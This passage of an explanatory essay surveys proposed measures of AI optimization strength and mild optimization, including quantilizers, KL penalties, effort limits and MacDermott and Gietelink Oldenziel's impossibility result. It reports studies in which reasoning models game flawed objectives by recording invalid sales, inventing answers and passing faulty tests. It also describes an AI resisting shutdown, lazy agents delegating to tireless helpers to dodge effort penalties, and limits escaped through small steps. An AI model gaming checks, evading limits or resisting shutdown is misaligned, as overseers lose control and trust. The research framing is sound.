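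Two AI safety researchers, Alex Turner and Rohin Shah, discussed whether the framework could express mild optimization. Turner described a mild system as one that lands at random somewhere in the large set of states that satisfy a proxy, instead of in the small set that maximizes it. He said quantilizing is one way to do this but is sensitive to how one divides the world into states. Shah replied that expressing mild optimization would require a graded notion of how good a state is, like a utility function, whereas Flint's definition has only a target that a system reaches or misses. He also objected that Turner was treating the target as something designers build into an AI, when the definition was meant to describe observed behaviour. Turner answered that one could draw wider or narrower neighbourhoods around the best states, so a system that reliably produced one dog fewer than the maximum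 would still count as optimizing for dogs.

Applied to the eight plans, Turner's suggestion gives the maximizer a target set of plan 8 alone and the milder system a target set of plans 7 and 8. The maximizer's set lies inside the other, so the maximizer is stricter whatever the weights. A system that ends up with either plan 5 or plan 8 can't be ranked against the milder one without weights, because neither target set contains the other. Others proposed dropping the target set and looking for a steady rise in utility despite disturbances, partly because a vehicle built to go ever faster has no end state. Flint worried that if one may choose the utility function freely, every system will show rising utility under some choice.

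A large target set doesn't make a system harmless, either. "At least one car is pink" is true in an enormous number of states, so an AI that aims for it gets a low score. But if the same AI repaints the car after every scratch and undoes every attempt to switch it off, it is extremely robust. Shah thought that increasingly general AI systems might come to resist that kind of disturbance. Robustness is therefore the better warning sign of Flint's two quantities, though it is harder to measure.

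### Adequate solutions and five-minute limits

A designer might limit an AI's work instead of measuring its success, for example by capping the steps it takes, the options it examines or the minutes it runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky included such limits in a 2022 list of principles for corrigibility, meaning an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to limit the damage done by its designers' mistakes. He published the list in a co-written online novel, where it comes from a fictional world whose researchers have planned how to build a limited AI in an emergency.

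In his entry on mild optimization, Yudkowsky advised designers to have every part of the AI look for an adequate solution to a problem, not the best one, and stop once it has found one. The exception is a small formal problem that the designers fully specified in advance. He reasoned that searching very hard leads to an extreme solution. Pushing one quality to its extreme also pushes everything correlated with it to extremes, and extreme conditions are more likely to break something.

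Several other entries depend on this one:

- **Task limits.** The AI gets a job bounded in space, time, knowledge and effort. In programmers' terms, it may repeat a step a fixed number of times but never "until done". It lists ten members of a category, never all of them, and it looks for a strategy until it finds one or five minutes have passed. If the job is to fill a cauldron, a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron must count as just as good as 99.99%.
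- **Bounded utilities and probabilities.** Utilities run from 0 to 1, and ordinary outcomes cover most of that range. If a possibility with a probability below one in a million still seems to matter for the plan, the AI stops and reports an error.
- **Conservatism.** If an ordinary banana will solve the problem, the AI doesn't engineer a special one.

Bounds on utility achieve little without mild optimization, as the pink car example showed. The same applies to low impact, the subject of another entry. Yudkowsky warned that an AI told to reduce its impact as much as possible might try to freeze the whole universe, or might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, to reduce the cure's effect on the world.

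The time limits and the bounds on utility need numbers but no reference distribution, while other entries do need one. Yudkowsky also applies conservatism to the AI's reasoning, where he advises choosing a solution that is "unsurprising" relative to the AI's probability distribution, but not the least surprising one, since that would be another extreme. Suppose the AI may not choose anything with more than 4 bits of surprise, meaning a probability below 1/16. It may choose Plan 8 if the distribution gives the plan a probability of 1/2, but not if the probability is 1/64.

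His account of low impact also depends on a comparison. Flooding the workshop counts as an impact because it isn't a normal consequence of filling a cauldron, where "normal" means averaged over many ways of filling one, and that average requires weights. Another entry says that solutions should have reasonably short descriptions in the operators' own concepts, which means measuring length in a chosen language, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Which "adequate" solution the AI finds first depends on the order of its search, as with any satisficer.

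A commenter on the challenge said that these are principles for people to follow while they design a system, and that some would be dangerous as goals for the system itself. The distinction matters for effort limits because a goal of using as little time as possible gives a program one more thing to optimize, while a timer that stops it after five minutes does not.

### A price on reasoning

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who answered the challenge, proposed that the AI lose some utility every time it flips a bit while reasoning. The penalty is very small at first and then rises steeply.

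The eight plans show how a penalty on effort works. Suppose a system decides in advance to examine $k$ of them, chosen at random, and takes the best one it finds. Its expected score is $9k/(k+1)$.

| Plans examined | Expected score | After a charge of 0.4 per plan | After a charge of 0.1 per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
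| 8 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

With a penalty of 0.4 per plan, it is best to stop after four plans, and with a penalty of 0.1, it is best to examine them all. Like the KL penalty, the effect of this penalty depends on the scale of the utilities. If all the scores double and the penalty stays at 0.4, the best number of plans to examine rises from four to six. A fixed limit of four plans doesn't have this problem. Kulveit's rising penalty partly avoids it when the utilities run from 0 to 1, because no result can then outweigh a penalty above 1.

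Effort meets one of the requirements for a restraint, since designers can turn it up and down, and an engineer can measure it by reading a counter. The reading is a fact about the machine, but the same limit can have different effects on different lists. If plan 1 is listed 57 times, once for each folder colour, the list grows from eight entries to 64. A system that examines four entries at random then has a 1/16 chance of finding plan 8, compared with 1/2 on the original list.

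The more serious weakness is that search effort is a poor measure of effects. In the earlier example of two equally easy buttons, one produces a perfect world and the other a taco. Similarly, the name of the catalyst used in the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, takes only a few bits to write down, but someone who knows it can make fertilizer for millions of people or explosives. A system that finds such a powerful option early in its search will stay well within its effort limit. The limit reduces the chance of finding dangerous options only if they are hard to find.

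The amount of search also depends on when counting starts. A system that follows a stored instruction to use plan 8 examines no plans, but someone or something may have examined all eight to write the instruction. Today's AI systems do much of their searching during training, so a limit on the finished system doesn't cover that search.

### Lazy agents and tireless helpers

*Laziness in ai*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests having an AI minimize either the energy its plan consumes or the computation it takes to find the plan. Minimizing computation would favour simple plans, which people could also follow more easily. But a plan that takes little computation to find, such as "build a machine that does the rest", may consume any amount of energy.

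The standard objection to lazy AI is that it may build an AI that isn't lazy to do its work. *Can we just make it lazy?*, on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's website If Anyone Builds It, compares it to a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind and hand over all the work. Arbital's *Mild optimization* had already made the same point about satisficers, which lack reflective stability.

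Penalizing an agent for its own thinking makes the problem worse because it gives the agent a reason to build a helper, whereas a satisficer only lacks a reason to avoid one. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 for each plan examined, and starting a helper that examines all eight plans incurs the same penalty as examining one. After penalties, the agent gets 5.6 if it does the work itself and $8-0.4=7.6$ if it delegates.

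The obvious fix is to count the helper's work as well. Delegating then yields only 4.4, so the agent no longer gains from it. In the open world, however, it is hard to tell which computing belongs to the helper. If all computing everywhere counts against the agent, it can improve its score by switching off other people's machines. To prevent that, designers could count only computing that would not have happened otherwise, but they would then need a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. One commenter on a related proposal wanted to count negentropy, the usable order that every physical process consumes, so that no helper's work would be left out. The sun consumes negentropy too, so this version would need the same forecast.

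*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* acknowledges that any penalty on thinking that people can actually specify will probably have loopholes, and that some of the best strategies will exploit them. A flawed penalty may still offer some protection if it makes the agent search less at the outset, since the agent is then less likely to find the loopholes. This is a reasonable hope for obscure loopholes that take a long search to find, but delegation would probably be among the first ideas of any capable planner.

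Training might help, since developers could build practice problems that penalize an AI for doing more than a task needs. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, grants this but predicts that companies won't pay for it and that the laziness wouldn't last in an AI capable enough to develop miracle cures. Neither prediction is based on an experiment.

### When effort turns back into KL divergence

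By then, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had worked out a mathematical theory of decisions by agents whose thinking uses resources. Their 2012 paper, *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, began with a gas molecule that moves freely in a box. Using a piston to confine the molecule to an eighth of the volume settles 3 bits of information about its location and takes work proportional to that information. They treated a decision similarly, as a change from one distribution of behaviour to a narrower one.

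The argument assumes that the cost of making something happen depends only on its prior probability, is higher for less probable things, and adds up over successive steps. If $f(p)$ is the cost of a step with probability $p$, and a step with probability $q$ follows it, then $f(pq)=f(p)+f(q)$. The function $f$ must therefore be a logarithm. For an agent whose behaviour before deliberation is $Q$, these assumptions lead back to the KL penalty, with $Q$ as the reference distribution and $1/\alpha$ as the penalty's weight. When $\alpha$ is zero the agent follows $Q$, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes a maximizer.

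The link with effort is clearest in a later version. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, modelled deliberation as drawing options at random from a reference set $B$ until one lands in a target set $A$. The expected number of draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{1}{\Pr(A\mid B)},$$

and the cost is proportional to its logarithm. An agent that draws plans until it gets plan 8 needs 8 draws on average from the uniform reference, 64 if plan 8 has a probability of 1/64, and 2 if it has a probability of 1/2. The logarithms are the 3, 6 and 1 bits that this behaviour scored at the start, when the only measure was distance from the reference.

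The theory has advantages over a plain count of steps. Splitting an option into variants leaves the effort unchanged, provided the variants' probabilities add up to the old option's. The theory also avoids a regress. An agent that tries to maximize utility minus the effort of thinking has a new and usually harder problem, which itself takes effort to solve. Ortega and colleagues therefore assumed that the agent runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee. An observer who sees where it stopped could describe it as having traded utility against effort, although the agent never made that calculation.

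But this is the effort of a blind search, which would take about $2^{300}$ random draws in the earlier subtraction example, while ordinary subtraction takes a few hundred steps. Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) had left for future work how this effort relates to computing time and memory. Steps on a real machine can be counted without $Q$, which the theory needs to define its bits.

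This reference is less arbitrary than the earlier ones in one respect. $Q$ stands for what the agent would do without deliberating, which is a fact about the agent, and we can observe it in some systems. For example, if a language model can answer with or without reasoning first, we can sample $Q$ by having it answer without reasoning. The distance between the two sets of answers would show how much reasoning changes them. It would not show how strongly training had already shaped the answers given without reasoning, so a model that exploits a flawed objective without any reasoning would score zero.

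### What reasoning budgets do in language models

Users can now set how long many language models reason, so researchers can test whether the models exploit flawed objectives more when they reason longer. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers and users don't want. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, one instruction file is empty, and a model can pass the check by inventing an answer. In two coding settings, one test has the wrong expected result, so only an incorrect program can pass every test.

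They ran six models from 2025 at low and high reasoning effort. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens (words or parts of words) and high effort meant 16,000, about 6.5 times as many. The other models had built-in "low" and "high" settings. Overall, all six exploited the flaws more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one task in which more reasoning led to less exploitation. In the sales task, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 recorded more.

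The two Claude models had their highest rate of exploitation, or tied for it, with reasoning switched off. This is a problem for using effort as a safety setting, since the lowest setting was no safer than the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had considered this possibility beforehand. If a model exploits flaws by something like instinct but reasons in broadly acceptable ways, more reasoning gives it a chance to reconsider.

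The experiment is a weak test of the cases that worry safety researchers most. It deliberately uses flaws that take little ability to exploit, so that weak and strong models can be compared. A model doesn't need a long search to find an empty file. A limit of a few thousand tokens might well make a large difference when a harmful strategy takes days of planning to discover, but these results neither support nor contradict that.

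Training had a much clearer effect than the reasoning budget. The same team compared four pairs of openly available models, with one model in each pair having had further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. This training raised the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. Part of the increase reflects ability, because before the training some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

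*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a smaller experiment on training itself. A deliberately fake reward favoured answers that contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering learned to use the word sooner than models that didn't, but both eventually used it nearly all the time. Under an ordinary reward, the reasoning model used fewer bulleted lists than the other model and more phrases that bait the user into continuing the conversation. Reasoning seems to have affected how fast the models learned to exploit the reward, and in what style, more than how much they eventually exploited it.

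More effort doesn't reliably improve performance on the stated objective either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tasks on which models became less accurate as they used more reasoning tokens.

Models don't necessarily keep to a token budget, either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, didn't reliably stay within a limit stated in its instructions. The paper also tested training with a reward that depended on length. Penalizing only answers that ran over the limit gave inconsistent results. Penalizing any answer more than 100 tokens away from the budget, in either direction, gave consistent results but reduced accuracy somewhat. An operator can always cut a model off from outside, but a model that stops by itself at the right length has learned to hit a target.

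## 2023: six requirements and an impossibility result

By 2023 researchers had proposed several measures of optimization strength, each with a known fault, but nobody had formally stated what a good measure should do. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to do so in *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They followed the example of Claude Shannon, who in 1948 listed a few properties that a measure of information should have and showed that only one kind of formula has them all. They hoped to derive a measure of optimization from utility functions as Shannon had derived his measure from probabilities.

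They took three things as given. The reference distribution $D$ describes what happens without optimization, $P$ is the distribution of outcomes that the system brings about, and $U$ is the utility function. The measure turns these into a number, $\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U)$, and they wanted it to meet six formal requirements:

| Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Continuity | A small change in $D$, $P$ or $U$ changes $\mathrm{OP}$ only slightly |
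| The unit of utility doesn't matter | $\mathrm{OP}(D,P,aU)=\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U)$ for every $a>0$ |
| The zero of utility doesn't matter | $\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U+b)=\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U)$ for every $b$ |
| Zero when expected utility is unchanged | $\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U)=0$ if $\mathbb{E}_P[U]=\mathbb{E}_D[U]$ |
| Strict monotonicity | $\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U)>\mathrm{OP}(D,P',U)$ if $\mathbb{E}_P[U]>\mathbb{E}_{P'}[U]$ |
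| Linearity in mixtures | $\mathrm{OP}(D,\lambda P+(1-\lambda)P',U)=\lambda\,\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OP}(D,P',U)$ for $0\le\lambda\le1$ |

The unit and the zero shouldn't matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a preference ordering doesn't fully determine the numbers that represent it. Linearity means that a system that follows each of two behaviours half the time gets the average of their values. It holds exactly when each outcome has its own score and the system's value is the average of those scores. Shannon's theory has this structure, since the entropy of a source is the average information in its messages.

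A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, so it shouldn't simply be expected utility under another name. A measure is weird if, for example, it changes drastically when someone adds an outcome that never happens.

### Why only expected utility is left

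*Optimisation Measures* proves in Proposition 1 that a measure meets the six formal requirements only if it is expected utility, shifted and rescaled. The original proof uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but school algebra is enough. The algebra starts by fixing a reference $D$ and a utility function $U$ that assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

Any distribution is a mixture of certainties. A coin that lands heads three times in four, for example, is 3/4 of "certainly heads" and 1/4 of "certainly tails". Let $s(x)$ be the value of the measure when outcome $x$ is certain. Linearity then gives

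$$\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U)=\sum_x P(x)\,s(x).$$

Next, two distributions with the same expected utility must get the same value. Suppose $P$ and $P'$ had equal expected utility but $P$ had a higher value. Mix a tiny chance of the best outcome into $P'$. Its expected utility is now above that of $P$, so by monotonicity its value must be higher too. But linearity means that a tiny change in the mixture moves the value only a tiny distance, which isn't enough to close the gap. (If $P$ already has the highest possible expected utility, mix a tiny chance of the worst outcome into $P$ instead.)

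Let $b$ be the best outcome and $w$ the worst. For any outcome $x$, set

$$t=\frac{U(x)-U(w)}{U(b)-U(w)}.$$

A gamble that gives $b$ with probability $t$ and $w$ otherwise has expected utility $U(x)$, the same as getting $x$ for certain. It must therefore have the same value:

$$s(x)=t\,s(b)+(1-t)\,s(w).$$

Since $t$ rises in a straight line with $U(x)$, so does $s(x)$. We can write $s(x)=k\,U(x)+c$, where $k$ is positive because the best outcome must score more than the worst. Averaging over $P$ gives $k\,\mathbb{E}_P[U]+c$. This must be zero when $P=D$, so $c=-k\,\mathbb{E}_D[U]$ and

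$$\mathrm{OP}(D,P,U)=k\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[U]-\mathbb{E}_D[U]\big).$$

The factor $k$ may depend on $D$ and $U$ but not on $P$. Doubling all the utilities doubles the bracket, so $k$ must halve to keep the measure the same. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change the bracket, so $k$ must not change either. The measure is therefore the gain in expected utility divided by a yardstick, $1/k$, which is itself an amount of utility. Conversely, any such formula meets all six requirements if $k$ is positive and varies continuously.

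Taken literally, the requirements contradict one another when the utility function is flat, meaning that every outcome has the same utility. No behaviour gains anything in that case, so the measure must be zero. But repeatedly halving any utility function brings it ever closer to a flat one without changing the measure, so continuity would make the measure zero for every utility function. The proposition therefore needs an exception for flat utility functions, which is harmless because nobody needs to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal that all outcomes satisfy equally.

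### What the result rules out

The yardstick still leaves a choice. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested giving up on bits and measuring gains either in standard deviations of utility under the reference or as a share of the largest possible gain. One could also divide by the difference between the best and worst outcomes. The table applies all three to a system that always picks plan 8, with a uniform reference over eight plans:

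| Yardstick | Plans score 1 to 8 | Plan 8 scores 1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation under the reference | 1.53 | 2.65 |
| Largest possible gain over the reference | 1 | 1 |

For a single task and a fixed reference, all three yardsticks rank behaviours by expected utility and differ only in their units, so the measure adds nothing to expected utility. If designers divided by best minus worst and set a limit of 0.3 on the first task, they would forbid expected scores above $4.5+0.3\times7=6.6$. Like a satisficer's threshold, this limit would not distinguish an ordinary way of scoring 6.6 from a bizarre one.

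The yardstick matters when comparing tasks, and there the result is less conclusive. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledged that a factor depending more subtly on $D$ and $U$ might still be interesting. Because "interesting" has no formal definition, they called the proposition "moderately strong evidence" that no measure meets all seven requirements.

The proposition also doesn't show that a measure needs a reference distribution. Every candidate had one as an input, so the result shows how hard the problem is even with a reference. Without a reference, the requirement of zero for unchanged expected utility no longer makes sense, but a simple formula meets the other five:

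$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[U]-U(w)}{U(b)-U(w)}.$$

This is just expected utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It doesn't depend on a reference distribution, but it depends on which outcomes count as possible. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 to the eight plans raises the value for always picking plan 1 from 0 to more than 0.99.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses the same 0-to-1 scale to measure how sharply a decision-maker favours better options. In its model, the odds between two options $r$ and $s$ depend on their expected utilities $\eta_r$ and $\eta_s$:

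$$\ln\frac{P(r)}{P(s)}=\alpha\,(\eta_r-\eta_s).$$

The sensitivity $\alpha$ could measure optimization strength using a system's choices instead of its gains. Its value depends on the utility scale, because doubling the utilities and halving $\alpha$ predicts the same choices. Setting the utility of the worst consequence to 0 and that of the best to 1 fixes the scale. If a system then picks each of the eight plans twice as often as the one ranked just below it, the odds of plan 8 against plan 1 are 128 to 1, and $\alpha=\ln128\approx4.9$.

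This is useful for comparing systems on one fixed list of consequences, but it doesn't avoid the earlier problems. Adding a consequence worth −992, which such a system would practically never choose, raises $\alpha$ to 693 with no visible change in behaviour. The model also has a built-in reference, because an $\alpha$ of zero means that every listed option is equally likely. Listing an option twice therefore changes what counts as no optimization.

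### Where the earlier measures fail

Yudkowsky's 2008 score meets three of the requirements. It depends only on the order of the outcomes, so the unit and zero of utility don't matter, and its expected value is linear by construction. *Optimisation Measures* shows with a small example that it isn't monotonic. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A system that always achieves the middle one has an expected utility of 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so it scores $\log_2(3/2)\approx0.58$ bits. A system that tosses a coin between the worst and the best has an expected utility of only 2, but it scores

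$$\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot\log_2 3\approx0.79\text{ bits}.$$

The score also fails the requirement that it be zero when expected utility is unchanged. A system that reproduces the reference distribution averages 0.72 bits, because some outcomes score above zero and none can score below it. The score isn't continuous either. If the worst outcome's utility rises gradually from 0, the middle outcome's score stays at 0.58 bits until the two utilities are tied at 3, when it drops to zero.

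Altair's 2012 proposal depends on the zero of utility, while the "bits" in Wentworth's equivalence depend on its unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had therefore tried a variant of Yudkowsky's score that weights each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one, $w$:

$$-\log_2\frac{\sum_{y\succeq x}D(y)\,\big(U(y)-U(w)\big)}{\sum_{y}D(y)\,\big(U(y)-U(w)\big)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the reference's expected utility, above the minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as $x$. The formula was meant to make the second-best of three outcomes count for more when it is almost as good as the best, but it doesn't. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second-best gets a fraction of 1 and a score of zero, whatever its utility.

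*Towards Measures of Optimisation* itself objects that the formula is sensitive to the worst outcome. With the eight plans and a uniform reference, plan 8 scores $\log_2(28/7)=2$ bits. Adding an imaginary disaster with utility −1,000 and zero probability raises that score to almost 3 bits, although the paper argues that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. The score rises because all eight plans are about equally good compared with the disaster, so the formula reduces to Yudkowsky's. The objection still holds, since an outcome that never happens shouldn't raise the score by half.

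A commenter suggested measuring utility from the status quo instead of from the worst outcome. If the status quo means the reference's expected utility, the denominator becomes zero. A different fixed point could avoid this, but the fraction might be negative and would still depend on the choice of point.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, proposed giving up linearity. His idea was to measure how much one would have to disturb the reference in order to do at least as well as the system did. Using KL divergence for the disturbance, the formula is

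$$\min_{P':\ \mathbb{E}_{P'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_P[U]}\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,P').$$

A system that changes the world a lot gets little credit if a much smaller change would have been as good. *Optimisation Measures* calls the rest of what the system does "wasted motion".

Suppose the reference is a fair coin, heads is the better result, and the system raises the chance of heads to 3/4. With only two outcomes, the nearest distribution that does as well is the system's own, so

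$$\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,P)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{3/4}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}\approx0.21\text{ bits}.$$

Quantilizers and KL penalties use the divergence in the other direction, which gives nearly the same number here:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,D)=\tfrac34\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/2}+\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2}\approx0.19\text{ bits}.$$

For a system that makes heads certain, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,D)$ is 1 bit, but $\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,P)$ is infinite because tails happens half the time under the reference and never under the system. By Garrabrant's measure, turning a 99.9% chance of success into certainty therefore takes an infinite amount of optimization.

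The coin also shows how linearity fails. A coin with a 3/4 chance of heads is an even mixture of a fair coin, which scores 0, and a certain head, which scores infinity. A linear measure would give it the average of those two scores, which is infinite, but this measure gives it 0.21 bits. In Shannon's terms, this measure has a counterpart to entropy but none to the information in a single outcome.

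Statisticians already had a practical use for the same quantity. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) uses it in choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Shekhar and Agrawal (2026), in *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints*, explain what it means in terms of evidence. Someone who watches draws from one distribution and wants to reject the claim that its mean is $\mu$, with at most a probability $\delta$ of rejecting a true claim, needs on average at least

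$$\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{\text{least divergence to a distribution with mean }\mu}$$

observations. For the coin, the observer watches the reference and asks whether it could be doing as well as the system. With $\delta=0.01$ the answer takes at least $6.64/0.21\approx32$ tosses. A low value thus means that doing nothing is hard to tell apart from doing as well as the system, at least by watching results. This gives Garrabrant's bits a meaning outside the formula, as Shannon's bits have in the length of messages.

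For losses, *Optimisation Measures* subtracts the smallest change to the system's distribution that would raise its expected utility to the reference's. According to the post, the combined measure meets every requirement except linearity. This is true for gains, except with flat utility functions or references that give some outcomes zero probability, but monotonicity fails for losses. Suppose outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the reference averages 1.5. A system that always gets 1 scores −1 bit, while one that tosses a coin between 0 and 2 scores −0.21 bits, although both average 1. A very slightly improved version of the first system would have a higher average than the second but still score lower. A footnote suggests instead using the smallest change to the reference that would make it do as badly as the system. This avoids the problem because it depends only on the system's expected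 utility.

### Low readings and hidden costs

The eight plans show how the measure relates to the two standard restraints. The last column swaps the direction of the divergence:

| Behaviour | Expected score | Distance from uniform reference | Garrabrant's measure | With direction swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plan 8 | 8 | 3 bits | infinite | 3 bits |
| Quantilizer, $q=1/4$ | 7.5 | 2 bits | 1.91 bits | 1.62 bits |
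| KL penalty, one point per bit | 7.03 | 1.04 bits | 1.11 bits | 1.04 bits |
| Always plan 7 | 7 | 3 bits | 1.07 bits | 1.01 bits |

With the direction swapped, the system under the KL penalty moves no further from the reference than its expected score requires. If a closer distribution did at least as well, it would score higher after the penalty, so the system would have chosen it. The quantilizer moves about 0.4 bits further than its expected score requires, but in exchange it firmly limits how much more likely it makes any single option.

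The last row shows why a low value doesn't guarantee safety. Always choosing plan 7 makes it eight times as likely as before. If that plan has a hidden harm, the expected harm also rises eightfold, which the ordinary distance of 3 bits reflects. Garrabrant's measure is only 1.07 bits, because a mixture of plans closer to the original distribution would have achieved the same average score. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm depends on what the system actually does, so it doesn't carry over to a measure based on a mixture the system could have used instead.

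Garrabrant's version is also sensitive to imaginary outcomes, this time at the top. Suppose we add a ninth plan, worth a million, that has no chance of happening under the reference and that the system never chooses. Shifting 3.5 millionths of the probability to this plan is then enough to match a system that always picks plan 8, so the measure falls from infinity to about 0.000005 bits. This looks like the kind of weirdness that the seventh requirement was meant to exclude. One could consider only distributions that the system can bring about, but would then have to specify which those are.

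Swapping the direction solves this problem, because the divergence becomes infinite for any distribution that uses an outcome the reference excludes. Outcomes that are rare under the reference can still cause problems. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed references, in which the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They proved that for any target average and any positive divergence, however small, some distribution reaches that average while staying within that divergence of the reference.

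Suppose that under the reference distribution, the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so a score above a million has a chance of one in a trillion. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score, with a divergence from the reference of only about 0.0002 bits. A higher cut-off gives the same gain with even less divergence, so the smallest divergence needed for a gain of any size is effectively zero. If the reference is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain, so the measure gives sensible results.

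Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score language models' answers, and found that the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A language model that used the best sequence they found in 1% of its answers would move about 19 bits from its normal behaviour, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but Kwa and colleagues warned that errors in future ones could be heavy-tailed.

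### Difficulty, orderings and sequences

Some readers questioned the requirements themselves. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagined someone who wants as much income as possible and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity means that taking it shows more optimization than the robbery. The commenter saw no reason to assume this, because how hard an outcome is to achieve is separate from how desirable it is.

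The reply called this very reasonable but countered that we may want to credit only useful optimization. Being able to rob banks isn't so impressive in someone who neither enjoys it nor earns much from it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were willing to give up the two requirements about expected utility if someone had a good argument for doing so, but not the ones about unit and zero. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a measure that follows that pattern. It ignores the unit and zero of utility, but the worst possible policy can score as high as the best, because neither result is likely to be an accident.

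Altair had a different objection, that optimization may have nothing to do with utility functions. On this view, a system optimizes if its state moves up an ordering. Utility functions belong to agents, which have to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a good result and a 60% chance of a better one. Evolution makes no such comparisons. If Altair is right, the three-outcome example is no objection to Yudkowsky's score, because the example relies on utilities that the score was never supposed to use.

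Later work on orderings still faced the same comparisons. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post from the 2024 AI Safety Camp research programme, describes two systems. One reaches the best state half the time and the third-best the other half. The other reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. An ordering of states doesn't determine which system optimizes more. It also doesn't determine when to measure a system whose state gets worse for a while and then better. The post considers adding a reference distribution, perhaps by running a reference agent in the same environment, but finds that this turns the problem back into maximizing a number.

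Altair's own group, Dovetail, accepts in *Order-theoretic optimization* that comparing how strongly two systems optimize would typically need something more than an ordering, "like a probability measure, or even a utility function".

Some comparisons need neither a reference distribution nor a utility function. If one system is at least as likely as another to reach every level of the ordering, and more likely to reach some, it ranks higher under every reference distribution that gives each outcome some chance and every utility function that respects the ordering. Always choosing plan 8 beats always choosing plan 7 in this way. But the two systems in the three-outcome example can't be ranked this way, because one is more likely to get at least the middle outcome and the other is more likely to get the best. An ordering alone therefore ranks only some pairs of systems, and it doesn't measure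 how much stronger one is than the other.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising unexplored direction was sequences of choices. Shannon had required that the information in two independent events add up. They suggested a similar rule for optimization: going from $D_1$ to $D_3$ should count for as much as going from $D_1$ to $D_2$ and then from $D_2$ to $D_3$. They didn't work out the consequences, but for the measures in Proposition 1 these follow quickly. Writing $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ for the expected utilities, the rule is

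$$k(D_1)(E_3-E_1)=k(D_1)(E_2-E_1)+k(D_2)(E_3-E_2),$$

which simplifies to $k(D_1)=k(D_2)$ whenever $E_2$ and $E_3$ differ. The yardstick can't depend on the reference, so standard deviations and shares of the largest possible gain are out, while best minus worst survives. The reference then sets only the zero point, and it cancels when one subtracts one system's value from another's on the same task. In this narrow sense the reference becomes dispensable, but what is left is a difference in expected utility.

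Garrabrant's measure breaks the rule. Raising the chance of heads from 1/2 to 7/8 in one step scores 0.60 bits. If each step is measured from where the last one ended, going from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 7/8 scores $0.21+0.08=0.29$ bits, and a hundred equal steps score about 0.005 bits in total. A limit on this measure would therefore need a reference that stays fixed while the system works. Otherwise, the system could stay within the limit and still go any distance by taking small enough steps.

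## 2023 onward: agents that aim for a target value

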